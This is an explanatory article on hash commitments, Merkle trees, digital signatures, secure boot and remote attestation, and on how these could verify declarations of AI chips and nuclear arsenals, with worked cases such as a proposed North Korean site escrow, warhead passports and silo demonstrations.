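# Hash commitments and secure boot: proving what software or hardware is running, and their use in verifying limits on AI chips

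## Hash functions, commitments, signatures, secure boot and attestation explained

Hash commitments, secure boot and remote attestation help an outsider check what a machine runs when its owner will not show the code or the data. A hash commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only software with an approved signature. In remote attestation, a device sends an outsider a signed report of what hardware it is and what software it started. Manufacturers already use these techniques in phones, personal computers, game consoles and cloud services. Researchers have also proposed using them to check compliance with agreements that would limit the use of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models.

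Any such check has a prover, which must show that it complies, and a verifier, which checks. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a policy brief on arms control for military AI, explains why sending inspectors works badly on its own. Even good engineers often cannot read code produced by machine learning, and the outside of a drone does not show whether a person or an algorithm controls it. States and companies also guard their algorithms closely because they compete on them. Many experts had concluded that an inspector would need to read all of a system's software, since any unread part might hide the forbidden program, but full access is what the owner is least likely to grant.

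The same difficulty arises with AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that, before anyone deploys a future AI model on a large scale, developers must test whether it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. To enforce the rule, a verifier has to identify which models, data and code the chips used and then run the tests on them, while the prover keeps all three safe from theft. The verifier therefore needs a way to identify data without seeing it.

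### Cryptographic hash functions

A cryptographic hash function, written H, takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called the hash of the data. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of the three letters "abc" begins with ba7816bf, and the hash of a terabyte of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) is also 64 digits long. Anyone who runs SHA-256 on the same data gets the same hash, but changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, in a way no one can predict without doing the calculation.

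The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves hash functions for federal use. NIST's *Hash Functions* names three properties that an approved function should have:

- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen hash value, no one can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, no one can feasibly find a different input with the same hash.
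- Collision resistance: no one can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash.

The word "feasibly" matters in each case. Collisions must exist because there are far more possible inputs than 256-bit outputs, so the protection depends on how much computation it takes to find one.

With an n-bit hash, each guess at a preimage has a 1 in 2^n chance of being right, so an attacker who guesses needs about 2^n attempts. Finding a collision takes fewer attempts because the attacker can choose both inputs. Any k inputs form k(k−1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching, so a match becomes likely once k reaches about 2^(n/2). Philippe, Glaser and Felten give the same two figures for modern hashes of 256 or 512 bits in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. For SHA-256, finding a collision takes about 2^128 evaluations. A machine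 making a billion billion attempts per second would need about eleven trillion years to find a collision and about 4 × 10^51 years to find a preimage.

NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions and 256 bits against preimages. Its strength against second preimages is slightly lower for long inputs, at 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the input. A 32-mebibyte firmware file has 2^19 such blocks, which leaves 237 bits, a reduction of no practical importance.

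The property that matters depends on who might cheat. A prover who wants to swap one document for another after publishing its hash needs a collision, and can prepare both documents in advance. A verifier who wants to read the secret early needs a preimage. Someone who wants to get altered firmware to pass a check against an existing hash needs a second preimage. Of the three properties, collision resistance takes the least computation to break and is usually the first to fail as hash functions age, as it did with SHA-1, which NIST is retiring by the end of 2030.

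### Commitments and the chip-count example

To commit to a message m, the prover picks a random value r, computes

c = H(r || m)

and publishes c. The sign || means that the two strings stand end to end. To open the commitment later, the prover reveals r and m, and the verifier computes the hash again and compares it with c. If the prover never opens it, the verifier learns nothing more.

A commitment must be binding and hiding. It is binding because to open c as a different message m′, a prover would need an r′ such that H(r′ || m′) = c, which would be a collision. It is hiding because a verifier can't test a guess at m without also guessing r. Hiding requires slightly more than preimage resistance, since a function could make the whole input hard to recover and still leak part of it. Cryptographers therefore usually assume that the hash function behaves like a random one, and no one has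 found such a leak in SHA-256 or SHA-3.

The scheme fails without the random value. Suppose an agreement obliges a state to declare how many AI chips it holds, and everyone knows that the number is below ten million. The state wants to fix its number today and disclose it in a year, when its rival will do the same. If it publishes only the hash of the number, H(m), its rival can hash every number from 0 to ten million and find the one that matches. This takes seconds on an ordinary laptop. The attack works because the message had only ten million possible values, or about 23 bits' worth, and not because of any flaw in SHA-256. Philippe and colleagues require the values hashed in their own scheme to have high entropy, meaning a very large number of roughly equally likely possibilities.

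If the state puts a random 256-bit value r in front of the count before hashing, the rival has to search through 2^256 possible values of r, about 10^77, to test even one of the ten million candidate counts. Even a complete search would not identify the true count. Because the hash is also only 256 bits long, roughly six in ten of the wrong counts have at least one r that produces the same c, so a rival with unlimited computing power would find some six million counts that fit. The state has no feasible way to find any of these false openings either, so it remains bound to the count it chose.

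The parties must fix the length of r beforehand. Otherwise a state committing to 900,000 chips could choose an r ending in 4 and later claim that the 4 belonged to the message, which would then read 4,900,000. The state also needs a new r for each commitment, because if it reused r while its stock was unchanged, the same c would appear twice and reveal that the stock had not changed. Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, which the other side supplies, to the data being hashed. This shows that the prover produced the commitment after receiving that number.

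A commitment fixes a statement whether or not the statement is true. A state with six million chips can make a valid commitment to a figure of four million. But it has to choose the false figure before it knows what inspectors, satellites or defectors will reveal, and it cannot later change the figure to fit that evidence.

AI companies now use commitments too. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an AI model from Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Over 99% of the flaws had not yet been repaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without them readers had only the company's word. The researchers therefore published SHA-3 hashes of a selection of flaw reports and working attack programs. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the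 document once the disclosure process had ended, at most 135 days after they had reported the flaw. The hashes show only that the researchers held certain files on that date, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty". According to the post, preimage resistance both keeps the contents secret and prevents the company from swapping the files later. Preventing a swap actually depends on collision resistance, because the company wrote the documents and could in principle have prepared two versions with the same hash. With the 224-bit hashes it used, that would take about 2^112 attempts, which is far beyond what is feasible.

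The practice has since grown. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 such hashes on a public ledger, now using the 512-bit version of SHA-3. At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. The severity of the flaw appears once the software's maintainers have the report, and the software's name appears when their deadline to fix the flaw has passed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the hashed file as a document in a fixed format with the title, the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and about a dozen other items, none of which is random padding. Secrecy therefore depends on the text being hard to guess. To confirm a suspicion about a particular flaw, an outsider would have to reproduce the whole report exactly, including its timestamps. This makes the method safe for a long report, but it would be much less safe for a short form with a few fields,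 such as a declaration of chip numbers.

The "date committed" in the ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash was computed, so an outsider can rely only on the date the hash first appeared in public. A party that publishes many commitments could also open only the flattering ones. Anthropic's rule is that it never removes a hash from the ledger, even when it withdraws a finding, so that readers can count the unopened entries.

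### Merkle trees

Opening a plain commitment reveals everything it covers. A state that has committed to a full inventory of its chips may want to reveal the entry for one data centre and keep the others hidden. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this possible.

For a list of four data centres, the prover makes a separate commitment to each entry, each with its own random value, and gets four leaf values, L1 to L4. It then hashes them in pairs, so that A = H(L1 || L2) and B = H(L3 || L4), and hashes the results to get T = H(A || B). It publishes only T. To open the entry for the fourth data centre, the prover hands over that entry and its random value, plus the two hashes L3 and A. The verifier computes L4 from the entry and its random value, hashes L3 with L4 to get B, hashes A with B, and checks that the result matches T. Changing the entry would change L4,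 B and T in turn, so the prover is as firmly bound as with a single commitment.

Each doubling of the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a tree with N entries contains about log2 N hashes. If the state gave each of ten million chips its own leaf, the tree would have 24 levels (2^24 is about 16.8 million), and the proof for one chip would be 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. The full list of leaf values would be more than 300 megabytes.

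As before, the random value in each leaf keeps its entry secret until the prover opens it. The proof for the fourth data centre includes L3, the leaf for the third. If L3 were the bare hash of a short line such as "site 3, 0 chips", the verifier could find that line by guessing. If each leaf is a commitment, as Philippe and colleagues specify, the prover can open any selection of entries without revealing the others.

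A Merkle proof shows that a declaration included an entry, but it is harder to show that the declaration left nothing out. The parties can partly solve this by assigning a fixed leaf to every possible entry in advance, for example one for each serial number a chip could have, and marking the unused leaves "none". When the verifier asks about a serial number, the prover has to open its leaf, which either contains a declared chip or commits the prover to the claim that no such chip exists. If an inspector finds a chip whose leaf is marked "none", that proves the prover's claim was false.

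### Digital signatures

To show who published a commitment, the prover also needs a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check whether the signature is valid. No one can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature for one message fails the check on any other.

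In practice, the signer signs the hash of the message, because the hash is short. Weaknesses in the hash function therefore weaken the signature too. Someone who could produce a harmless file and a harmful file with the same hash could get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one.

A state that signs its commitment cannot later deny having made it. Philippe and colleagues extend this to declarations at regular intervals, with each signature also covering the hash of the previous period's signed commitment. Each declaration therefore commits the state to all its earlier ones. If a state declared its chips every quarter, then to change the spring figure it would also have to redo the summer and autumn declarations, which the other side already has copies of.

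A public key is just a long number, so the person checking a signature needs to know whose it is. They can learn this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular holder. A chip maker can issue a certificate for the key inside each chip it sells. A verifier who knows only the maker's public key can then check signatures from millions of chips.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the message, but that person could be a thief rather than the rightful owner. Keys and signature schemes also become less secure with age. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's newer post-quantum standards.

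### Secure boot

A signature on a program is useful only if something checks it before the program runs. Usually that something is another program, which someone might also have altered. Secure boot ends this regress in the hardware, with a small component that no one can rewrite after the chip has left the factory. Engineers call this component the root of trust, because all the later checks assume that it is correct. From there the process goes in stages:

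1. At the factory, the maker puts the first start-up code into read-only memory on the chip, the boot ROM. It also burns the hash of its public signing key into fuses, tiny links that an electric current can change once and never back. A hash takes up 32 bytes, where the key itself may need several hundred.
2. When the power comes on, the processor begins with the code in the boot ROM. This code fetches the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) from ordinary rewritable storage, together with a signature and the maker's full public key. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses.
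3. If the hashes agree, the boot ROM code uses the key to check the signature on the firmware, and hands over control only if the signature is valid. Otherwise the start-up stops, or the device enters a recovery mode in which it accepts nothing but a properly signed replacement.
4. The firmware carries the keys for the stage after it, often a bootloader, and makes the same kind of check. The bootloader in turn checks the core of the operating system.

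Each stage vouches for the next, and a change anywhere in the chain breaks a signature.

Signature checks alone do not stop an attacker, or an owner who wants to escape the restrictions, from reinstalling an old version of the firmware and exploiting a flaw that the maker has since fixed, because the old version's signature is still valid. To prevent this, makers include a security version number in the signed data of every release, and the chip keeps a counter that can only go up, often in another set of fuses. The start-up code compares the two. If the counter is at 7, release 6 will not start, even with a valid signature. The device usually raises the counter only after the new version has started successfully, because a faulty update could otherwise leave it unable to run either version. The number of fuses is limited, so a maker may raise the counter only for releases that fix security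 flaws.

Secure boot matters to a verifier because, as Baker and colleagues point out, system software (firmware and the operating system) constrains everything a chip does after it boots. If the approved software keeps a record of the chip's work, for instance, a chip with secure boot will always keep that record. In typical products the hardware vendor approves the software, but in an agreement between rival states the vendor may well be a company from the other side. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer this authority to a chosen verifier by revoking the vendor's key.

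They add two conditions for using secure boot in this way. First, the chip needs its own private key, which the prover can neither read nor overwrite, so that the system software can sign messages. Second, the secure boot feature must be at least tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves visible traces. If it is not also tamper-proof, meaning that interference is impossible, inspectors have to examine a random sample of chips for those traces. On products where the maker left secure boot optional, switching it off also counts as interference.

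The boot ROM, the read-only start of the chain, cannot be updated, so the only complete remedy for an error in it is a new chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Secure boot also checks software only at start-up. If someone later exploits a flaw in the signed software, every signature in the chain remains valid.

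### Measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot acts inside the device, and an outsider sees nothing of it. A remote verifier has no direct way to tell a machine that went through all the checks from one that never had any. Measured boot produces the evidence that a remote verifier needs. In this process each stage computes the hash of the next component before running it, and feeds that hash into a special register in a protected part of the hardware. The register changes by one rule only:

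register = H(register || hash of next component)

The register contains zeros at power-on, and no instruction can set it to a chosen value. After the firmware, the bootloader and the operating system have loaded, it holds a hash of a hash of a hash, which depends on all three components and the order in which they loaded.

Suppose someone has replaced the bootloader with a malicious one. The firmware hashes it before running it, so the register already differs from the expected value when the malicious code starts. That code can add further entries, but restoring the expected value would require an entry that produces one particular hash, and finding one takes around 2^256 attempts. The device also keeps a list of everything it loaded, called the event log. The log has no protection of its own and needs none, because anyone can apply the formula to its entries and check whether the result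 matches the register.

Measured boot does not block any software from running. A machine with altered software starts as usual, but the register holds a different value. This suits owners who want to run whatever they like and still be able to show on request what they are running. Many devices combine measured boot with secure boot.

The verifier obtains the value through remote attestation, an exchange that goes roughly as follows:

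1. The verifier generates a new random number, the challenge, and sends it to the device.
2. The protected part of the hardware signs the register value together with the challenge, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The device sends back the signed report, the event log and the maker's certificate for its key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate against the maker's public key and the signature against the key in the certificate. It confirms that the report contains the challenge it sent, and that the log leads to the signed register value. Finally it compares each hash in the log with a list of software that it accepts.

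The challenge prevents the owner from reusing old reports. Without it, the owner could save an honest report on Monday, install different software on Tuesday, and answer every later inquiry with Monday's report. The verifier picks a new 256-bit number for each challenge, so no earlier report can contain it.

Some weaknesses lie outside the cryptography. The owner of a dishonest machine can pass the challenge on to an honest one and return its answer. The verifier then has a true report about the wrong machine, so it needs to know which key belongs to which physical chip and where that chip is. The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker, which could issue certificates for imitations as well as for genuine chips. A verifier cannot tell from a hash alone what a program does, so someone has to study the source code, compile it into the exact file that the machine loads, and put that file's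 hash on the list used in the last step. If the owner refuses to show anyone the source code, attestation can still establish that ten thousand machines run the same program, or that the program has not changed since last month, but not what the program does.

### What each mechanism proves

Suppose the state in the earlier example has opened its commitment, declared four million chips, and equipped all of them with these features. The verifier can use hashes to check that the inventory is the one the state committed to a year ago and that a file of model weights has not changed by a single bit. Secure boot ensures that the chips start only with software the key holder approved, as long as the hardware is sound and the signing key is safe. Attestation lets each chip show a remote verifier what software it loaded, in response to a new request.

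None of this shows that the approved software is harmless. A program's signature records a decision by the key holder, who may have missed a flaw or judged poorly. The rules behind the approval may also be flawed. Baker and colleagues note that even if a verifier established beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scored below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities, a separate analysis would still have to show whether models within those limits are safe.

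Checking the four million declared chips also gives the verifier no information about a fifth million that the state never declared, because undeclared chips receive no challenges and send no reports. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres, and for large scattered collections of chips, as a separate task from checking declared chips. They also argue that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point in the whole arrangement, because a prover that intends to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. If the declared chips are very hard to misuse, that point will probably be an undeclared building, which the verifier would have to find using satellite images, whistleblowers, national intelligence services and inspections that trace where AI chips went.

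## A sealed declaration of nuclear sites: the escrow proposed for North Korea

Arms control agreements usually begin with declarations. Each side lists what it has and where, and inspectors compare the list with what they find. In the talks over North Korea's nuclear weapons that began in 2018, this first step was an obstacle. Earlier American plans had asked North Korea to declare at the outset the location, type and status of all its nuclear weapons, the facilities that had made, tested or stored them, and its stocks of nuclear material. If the talks collapsed, such a declaration would leave the United States with a list of targets to bomb. But the US government had publicly committed to verifiable denuclearisation and could hardly accept an agreement without a useful declaration.

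In 2019 Philippe and colleagues proposed what they call a cryptographic escrow. In an ordinary escrow, a third party keeps a document until both sides have met agreed conditions. The cryptographic version needs no third party. North Korea would write a complete declaration, keep it, and publish only a commitment to it. It would then reveal the declaration site by site as negotiations advanced.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) traces the idea to 1990, when the physicist Richard Garwin proposed commitments for declaring NATO and Soviet conventional forces in Europe. In 2005, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested using cryptography for nuclear declarations. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) then described an escrow for warhead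 stocks. A state would commit to the numbers, types and storage places of its warheads long before it was ready to publish them, so that it could later prove the history of any weapon it showed to inspectors.

### A leaf for every square mile

The North Korean escrow is a Merkle tree laid over a map. Philippe and colleagues take a rectangle that contains the whole country, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, and place a grid point at every minute of latitude and longitude (a sixtieth of a degree). Existing arms control agreements already give coordinates to this precision. The grid has

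(7 × 60) × (6 × 60) = 420 × 360 = 151,200

points. Neighbouring points are about 1.15 miles apart from north to south and 0.89 miles from east to west, so each point stands for roughly a square mile.

Every point has a key made of its two grid numbers, each written as nine binary digits. The south-eastern corner's numbers are 420 and 360, or 110100100 and 101101000 in binary, so its key is 110100100101101000. The 18 digits also give the point's path through a tree with 18 levels, where 0 leads down one branch at each fork and 1 leads down the other. The tree has room for 2^18, or 262,144, leaves, more than the grid needs.

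Each point has its own leaf, whether or not there is a site there. North Korea would probably declare between 100 and 200 sites, and the remaining 151,000 or so leaves would contain a commitment to "nothing here". Because every leaf includes a fresh random value, the leaf for an empty field looks no different from the leaf for a missile base, and the tree does not reveal how many sites there are. A grid with points every second instead of every minute would have 544 million points. If a tree becomes too large to be practical, the state can use other cryptographic structures that don't require it to store data for every empty point.

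Only the top hash becomes public. It is 256 or 512 bits long, so North Korean diplomats could bring it to the talks on a piece of paper. To reveal later what they declared about a point, they would hand over the contents of its leaf and the 18 hashes that connect it to the top. Those hashes total 576 bytes if each has 256 bits.

### Location first, inventory later

North Korea may be willing to admit that a storage site exists well before it is willing to say what is inside. Each leaf therefore contains one message nested in another:

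leaf = H(m0), where m0 = host's random number || inspectors' random number || site data || H(m1)

The outer message, m0, gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status. The inner message, m1, gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts and isotopic composition of the uranium and plutonium. When North Korea opens m0, the United States learns where the site is and receives the hash of the inventory, but not the inventory itself. North Korea can wait until shortly before an inspection to open m1, but by then it can no longer change the inventory it declared.

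The inner message needs its own random value. Opening m0 reveals the inner message's hash, and without that random value the United States could find the inventory by hashing guesses until one matched.

North Korea must have made the commitment after the inspectors gave it their random number and by the time the top hash was published. It therefore can't present a declaration it sealed years ago as a new one, though it could still copy old figures into a new commitment. The inspectors also can't check for their number until North Korea opens a leaf.

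Philippe and colleagues describe how the escrow would work during a freeze. North Korea would stop making weapon components and fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that weapons need) and put its existing weapons into monitored storage. It would also seal an inventory for every site and agree not to move anything between sites, which satellites could check. Inspectors would visit the opened sites one at a time, compare the contents with the inventories and attach tags with unique identifiers. Each match would make the unopened part of the declaration more credible.

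Confidence would grow faster if the inspectors could choose sites at random, but North Korea might prefer to choose them itself and start with those the United States already knows about. If 15 of 150 inventories were false, 20 visits to randomly chosen sites would have a chance of about 90 per cent of including at least one of them, while 20 visits to sites that North Korea picked might include none. Inspectors could not choose sites by drawing random points from the grid, because only about one point in a thousand has a site. North Korea would therefore also have to commit to a numbered list of its sites, which would disclose how many there are.

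### Asking about a suspected site

Even if every opened entry is correct, the declaration may be incomplete. Suppose American satellites detect suspicious construction in a remote valley. The United States gives North Korea the coordinates, which correspond to exactly one key, and North Korea proves what it sealed under that key. If it declared a site there, the two sides can plan an inspection for later. If the leaf records no site, a special inspection is needed to establish that nothing forbidden is happening there.

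The prospect of such an inspection makes omissions risky. If North Korea hides five sites and each has a one in five chance of being discovered over the years, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 67 per cent. Including a site has little downside at first, since nobody else can read the entry. Philippe and colleagues conclude that North Korea would have an interest in making the declaration complete from the beginning.

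The argument holds only if the United States is good at finding hidden sites and North Korea admits the special inspectors. A site that no one suspects will never prompt a challenge. With each challenge, North Korea also learns where American intelligence is looking, and the United States learns from the answer whether a particular square mile contains a site. If challenges were unlimited, the United States could reconstruct the whole target list with 151,200 of them, so an agreement would have to limit their number.

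The declared sites need inspections too. If a leaf lists ten warheads, only a visit can show whether the building contains ten or thirty.

### How long the seal has to hold

Disarmament could take decades, and hash functions do not always stay secure that long. NIST published SHA-1 in 1995, and in 2017 researchers produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Cryptographers had expected this for many years.

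A collision of this kind does not let a state change a declaration it has already sealed. That would take a second preimage, and nobody has found one in practice, even for SHA-1. A collision attack that became known in 2040 would therefore not by itself weaken a commitment made in 2030. The danger would be that a state secretly had the attack in 2030 and prepared two declarations with the same hash.

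Rival states may well suspect each other of having such secrets, particularly if one of them designed the hash function. They can respond by each choosing a function and combining the two. The simplest combiner puts the two hashes end to end:

H(x) = H1(x) || H2(x)

Two documents collide under H only if they collide under both H1 and H2, so the commitment stays binding as long as at least one of the functions is collision-resistant. Secrecy depends on both functions, because the state publishes both hashes and the other side could read anything that either one leaked about the input. Philippe and colleagues refer to more elaborate combiners that preserve each property the escrow needs as long as at least one of the functions has it.

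If doubts arise about a hash function, a state can also renew its commitment by hashing the same declaration with a newer function and publishing the new top hash. Every later opening must then match both hashes. The state must do this while the old function still resists second preimages, because afterward it could commit to a changed declaration that still matches the old hash.

In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much stronger attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The model also improved attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and the newer Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten, or little more than three bits of strength. The post does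 not mention SHA-2 or SHA-3, the hash families in current use.

The joint statement on cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on 5 December does not settle the question, because the companies name no algorithm, do not mention hash functions and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to NIST's post-quantum standards, public-key algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

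The official advice that week was also about public-key cryptography, which is used for digital signatures. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to make an inventory of their public-key algorithms and move faster to post-quantum ones. None of these documents reports a weakness in SHA-2 or SHA-3, but the companies have not said which algorithms they mean, so the documents do not rule one out.

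Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, described four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. One gives new methods that a future quantum computer could use to attack two of the post-quantum standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. The other three support the security of such systems. According to the joint statement, these papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's reported results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

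Hash functions may stay secure longer than signatures. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that public-key cryptography depends on a handful of neatly structured mathematical problems that too few people have studied, whereas designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers such as AES messy and hard to untangle. Green is writing about ciphers, but SHA-2 and SHA-3 also scramble data through many rounds of simple operations. A sealed declaration's signature is therefore likely to need replacing before its hash does. The state can easily do this in advance by signing the same top hash again under a new scheme.

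### Warhead passports

An escrow records the situation on a single day, but warheads move between bases, go in for maintenance and are eventually dismantled. Perry and Zhukov designed a system for the United States and Russia that tracks warheads through these changes. New START, the two countries' last treaty on long-range nuclear arms, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads, but it attributed warheads to missiles and bombers instead of tracking them directly. It did not cover shorter-range weapons. The US government estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 of those.

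In the new system every warhead has a "passport", a chain of records. Each time something happens to the warhead, its owner fills in up to eleven fields, including the time, place, operation and staff responsible. The owner commits to each field separately in a small Merkle tree and sends the top hash to the other country. One field contains the top hash of the previous record, so if an old record were changed, it would no longer match the hash stored in the next one. Until the owner opens that field, the other country cannot tell from the commitments which records belong to the same warhead.

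Each record comes with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the recipient check that a statement about hidden data is true without seeing the data. Here, the proof shows that the new record follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules. For example, time must have moved forward, a journey must have taken a permitted number of hours, and dismantlement must have happened at a designated facility.

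At agreed intervals, each country can choose a record and ask the other to open some of its fields. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, Russia learns that an American warhead underwent maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, and which earlier record belongs to the same warhead. The rules connect neighbouring records, so Russia can work out that the earlier one also listed Pantex as the location and "inactive" as the status, although the United States never opened it. In another example, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours when the rules allow 72 to 80 hours for the journey. Russia cannot prove that it kept to the rules, so it marks the record as an exception and reveals the reason. The United States can accept the explanation or ask a joint commission to investigate.

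The prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare a proof on a rented server, and checking the proof took less than 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 records a day, the volume that Perry and Zhukov use to estimate storage, about 260 such servers would have to run around the clock, which two nuclear powers could afford.

Much of the computation comes from the hash functions. Since neither country trusts a function that the other has chosen, the system joins the outputs of the American SHA-256 and a Russian standard, GOST R 34.11-94, end to end. Perry and Zhukov write that a weakness in one does not affect overall security, but this is true only of collisions, for the reason given above. They also suggest switching to Poseidon, which would reduce the computation needed to prove one typical step by a factor of more than 200 compared with SHA-256. Poseidon is faster to prove because its algebraic structure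 is simpler, but that structure also gives attackers more to work with, and Poseidon is not a national standard in either country.

The proofs depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that a large quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could forge proofs of compliance but could not read the hidden records.

A valid proof shows that the records obey the rules, but the records may still not match the warheads. The system takes its data from the inventory databases that both countries already keep. Perry and Zhukov expect these to be accurate, because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and foreign intelligence could expose false records. But a warhead that was never entered in the database produces no records, and the other side has no equivalent of the empty grid point to challenge. Perry and Zhukov accept that a treaty would still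 need on-site inspections.

### Empty silos without a treaty

A state may want to show restraint even without a treaty partner. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes demonstrative verification, in which the state announces a limit and a procedure, then proves its compliance to anyone who wants to check. One candidate is China, which has recently built about 350 missile silos. Independent experts estimate that only around 30 contain missiles.

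In the main example, a state with 300 silos promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in them, so at least 200 silos must be empty. The procedure has four steps:

1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos. It also makes a secret numbered list of 200 empty ones, adds a random number to each entry and publishes the hashes.
2. Every six months, on the day before a date fixed in advance, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. The source could be a lottery or a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake readings and public transport data.
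3. The state opens the two entries, and anyone can check them against the published hashes. The same random source then selects one of the two silos.
4. The next day, the state opens that silo for satellites to photograph. Alternatively, it streams the opening live and leaves a marker beside the silo that satellites can find later.

Satellites may not be able to see to the bottom of a silo, but Patton and Podvig argue that an open lid is itself evidence that the silo is empty, because a state would be unlikely to leave a missile and its warheads exposed to the weather. Their argument about timing is less convincing. They estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, and conclude that one day's notice is too short to empty a silo. On those figures, a fast crew might empty one within a day, although it would have to avoid being seen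 by satellites.

A larger gap is that the list could name the same silo twice. A state that secretly kept 150 missiles would have only 150 empty silos for its 200 entries. If it filled the other 50 entries with loaded silos, each demonstration would have a one in four chance of exposing it. It would be less likely to be caught if it listed 50 of the empty silos twice. Patton and Podvig propose drawing two entries to catch such duplicates, but the chance that both name the same silo is only about 1 in 400, which they concede is small. A zero-knowledge proof that all 200 entries are different would rule out duplicates.

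The worked example also uses ten-digit random numbers and prints only eight hexadecimal digits of each hash. This is enough for an illustration, but a real list would need longer random numbers and hashes. A graphics card could try every ten-digit number for all 300 silos in minutes, and with eight-digit hashes the state could find a false entry that matches a given hash after about four billion attempts.

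No state is known to have adopted any of these schemes. The talks with North Korea broke down in 2019 without an agreement. The team behind the warhead passport showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Patton and Podvig have outlined a field experiment that would use an empty missile silo or, if none is available, a suitable shaft.

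## Checking that inspected software has not changed: weapons code and treaty instruments

A state can replace a weapon's software minutes after an inspector has left, whereas moving a missile takes hours and satellites may see it. Mittelsteadt proposes using hashes to detect such a change. After examining a drone's code, an inspector computes its hash and takes the hash home. The owner can allow this because the hash does not reveal the code. On the next visit the inspector hashes the code again, and if the two values match, the drone contains exactly the code that passed the inspection.

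A matching hash does not show that the software stayed the same between visits, because the owner could have installed something else and then put the old version back. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests fitting the drone with a "hashing device" that would hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result. The device is so far only an idea.

### Opening only part of the code

The inspector has to read the code before hashing it, but may not need to read all of it. A drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, communications, fuel management and weapon release, which often run their own programs. Under Mittelsteadt's proposal, the owner opens a few of these subsystems, called verification zones, to the inspector and keeps the rest closed as quarantine zones.

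Suppose a treaty says that only a human may decide to use force. The inspectors read the weapon-release code, check that it contains no AI, and trace every possible source of a command to fire. They assume that every quarantine zone contains an AI, so the drone fails the inspection if a command to fire can come from one. It passes if such commands can come only from a human operator, through code the inspectors have read. The fuel management program and the operating system stay secret.

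Designers can separate the zones by not wiring them together. Where zones have to communicate, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, a short program that filters every instruction to the weapon. For example, it could accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject a command to fire from the same AI. An inspector could read and hash the whole checkpoint.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the subsystems of many current weapons are too interconnected for this, that a checkpoint may slow the system down, and that openness brings some risk of cyberattack. A checkpoint made only of software is also vulnerable to changes in the operating system, which carries messages between programs and controls the memory they run in. An altered operating system could present an AI's command to fire as the operator's without changing the checkpoint's hash. To rule this out, the weapon-release code would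 need its own processor, and inspectors would have to check the wiring as well as the code.

### Who computes the hash

Mittelsteadt discusses only one risk for hash records, that someone might break the hash function, and he considers this immensely improbable. Cheating can be much easier than that, because an owner who replaces the drone's software can also replace the part that reports the hash and have the new part send the old value every time.

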